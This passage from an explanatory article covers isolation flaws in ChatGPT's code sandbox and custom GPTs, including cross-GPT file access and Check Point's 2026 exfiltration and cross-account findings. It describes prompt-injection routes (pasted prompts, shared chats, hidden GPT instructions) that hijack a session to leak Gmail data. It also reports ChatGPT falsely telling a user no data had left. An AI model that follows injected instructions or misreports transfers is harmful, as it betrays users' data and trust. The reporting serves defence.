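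The notice, as The Decoder described it, also covered only Code Interpreter, so a builder who turned the tool off had no reason to suspect the network traffic. Shen and colleagues suggested an awkward workaround: uploading about 100,000 tokens of random text first so that ChatGPT would send that instead of the real files. They also recommended a better remedy, that OpenAI stop sending unneeded data to the browser. The notice was fair warning of one risk, but only OpenAI could fix the faulty restriction or the traffic.

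### Several GPTs in one conversation

After the May 2024 fix, one GPT could apparently still see another's files if the user brought both into the same chat, which users could do by typing @ and the second GPT's name. In late 2024, nynnelucca asked on OpenAI's community forum whether a GPT used this way could read the other's knowledge files (*Can a customGPT access the knowledge base of another customGPT*).

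Another member, polepole, replied that it could if both had Code Interpreter on. To demonstrate this, polepole opened one GPT, called a second into the chat and had the second list its files and package them for download. This showed only that a user could get the second GPT's own files. When nynnelucca tried it with two GPTs, the same thing happened, and the first GPT's files did not appear.

polepole then explained that the user had to interact with the first GPT at least once, after which both sets of files would be visible. nynnelucca replied that this was a "game changer", which suggests that it worked. The condition also fits Rehberger's observation that ChatGPT copied a GPT's knowledge files into the sandbox only when that GPT first ran Code Interpreter in a chat.

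A later poster could not reproduce the result with their own GPT and one by another creator, whether they alternated between the two in one chat or used a second tab. The failure across tabs would make sense if OpenAI now gave each conversation its own sandbox. The failure within one chat is harder to explain, but the sandbox may have timed out between messages, or one of the GPTs may never have run any code.

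If each conversation now has its own sandbox, GPTs in the same conversation would share it, whereas a separate sandbox for each GPT would have kept their files apart. The forum thread is therefore some evidence for one sandbox per conversation, though a few informal trials cannot establish what OpenAI changed in May 2024.

Sharing files within a conversation poses a much smaller risk to users than the original flaw did. In the finance example, the holiday planner could read the bank CSV after the fix only if the user brought the planner into the chat containing the file. Before the fix, opening the planner in a separate chat was enough. Some users will still not expect that inviting a GPT to answer one question also gives it access to their earlier uploads, and a notice when they invite it would help.

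Builders are less well protected, because they can't control which other GPTs a user calls. The trick Su and colleagues described, using an unprotected GPT to get at a protected one's files, could still work within one conversation. Giving every GPT session its own container, as Rehberger recommended, would prevent this if each GPT in a conversation counted as a separate session.

### Two further failures of isolation in 2026

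The block on internet access was the part of the sandbox's design that worked in 2024. In early 2026 Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, reported a hidden route from the sandbox to the internet. Its "personal doctor" demonstration used this flaw.

When the user in that demonstration asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT replied that it had not. According to Check Point Research, the model operated as if the sandbox could not send data out, so it did not treat the transfer as needing the user's permission. An outsider could use the same route to run commands inside the sandbox, bypassing the checks on the model's own actions.

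A user could also trigger the attack in ordinary ChatGPT by pasting in a malicious prompt, perhaps one that a website advertised as a productivity trick. A custom GPT made the attack easier because the builder could put the prompt in the GPT's instructions, and the user then only had to start chatting.

OpenAI, which fixed the flaw that February, told Check Point Research that it had already found the underlying problem. The Hacker News (2026) reported that there was no evidence of malicious use. It is not known how long the flaw had existed. If it existed before May 2024, a stranger's GPT could have taken a whole file from the shared sandbox and sent it out without using images or needing approval.

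Check Point's other finding was a flaw that crossed the boundary between different users' accounts, which the 2024 flaw never did. OffSeq's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* (2026) lists its publication date as 8 September 2026. Different accounts' sandboxes could not contact each other directly, but they could all reach the same internal OpenAI service. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes how the researchers left data on that service from one account's sandbox and read it from another's moments later.

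To get a stranger's files, an attacker needed the victim's own ChatGPT session to pick up the attacker's instructions, carry them out and leave the result where the attacker could collect it. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways to start the attack: a prompt the victim pasted in, a shared conversation the victim opened, or a custom GPT with the instruction hidden in its configuration. The victim then only had to send an ordinary message.

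In the demonstration, ChatGPT answered the victim's question while retrieving email data from the victim's connected Gmail account and passing it to the attacker. According to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), the only visible sign was a label next to the reply, and ChatGPT recorded that label after the data had been read.

This attack could therefore do more harm than the 2024 flaw. The shared sandbox had exposed only the files that a user or a GPT had put there, whereas this attack could use any service the victim had connected to ChatGPT. It also needed no outside server to receive the data, so checking image addresses or Actions would not have stopped it. The 2024 flaw was simpler to exploit, however, because listing a shared folder was enough to see the files.

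OpenAI confirmed that it had taken the internal service out of use, and the channel was closed by the time Check Point completed its report. According to medianet, Check Point traced a later compromise of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to the same service. That would mean the service was used in an attack, but it does not show that anyone used the channel against ChatGPT users.

Closing the channel did not make the model better at recognising malicious instructions. OpenAI has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully solved", eSecurity Planet reports. Strong isolation therefore matters because it limits what an attacker can gain when the model follows a malicious instruction. eSecurity Planet advises users to disconnect services they do not need and to choose the "Always ask" setting, which makes ChatGPT request approval before a connected app acts.

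### Review and retirement of the GPT Store

A custom GPT could deliver either of Check Point's attacks, and users depended on OpenAI to catch malicious GPTs. The latest public description of OpenAI's review seems to be from the store's launch in January 2024. The Thief GPT had already passed the automatic check by then.

Su and colleagues' survey of 1,000 GPTs gives some idea of how the review worked in the store's first months. They found eight that broke OpenAI's policies, including virtual girlfriends and a gambling assistant, and none that sent users to malicious websites. These numbers are low, but the team identified the policy violations by hand and may have missed some.

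Popularity was not a reliable sign of safety either. Su and colleagues suspected two GPTs of inflating their usage figures to rise in the rankings. One of them, a calculator, went from zero to 25,000 conversations in one day in March 2024 while gaining fewer than 50 ratings.

OpenAI is replacing custom GPTs, the store's main product, with plugins, which combine reusable instructions with connected apps. The change affects all ChatGPT plans, according to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*. Blanco (2026) reports in *Retiro de GPT personalizados* that links to GPTs will lead to an inaccessible page from 11 December 2026. Enterprise workspaces with an approved extension have until 28 February 2027, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Custom GPTs werden abgeschaltet*.

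Builders can convert a GPT into a plugin. Januschewsky reports that instructions, knowledge files and connected apps carry over, but Actions do not. Each new plugin also starts out private, and people who used the old GPT do not automatically get access. A malicious builder who converted a GPT would therefore lose its existing audience and its direct connection to the builder's own server.

Builders who convert a GPT to a plugin should still check its knowledge files first, because anyone they share the plugin with may be able to obtain those files. No published test yet shows whether plugins protect the files any better than GPTs did. Builders should check connected apps just as carefully, since the Gmail demonstration worked through that kind of access.
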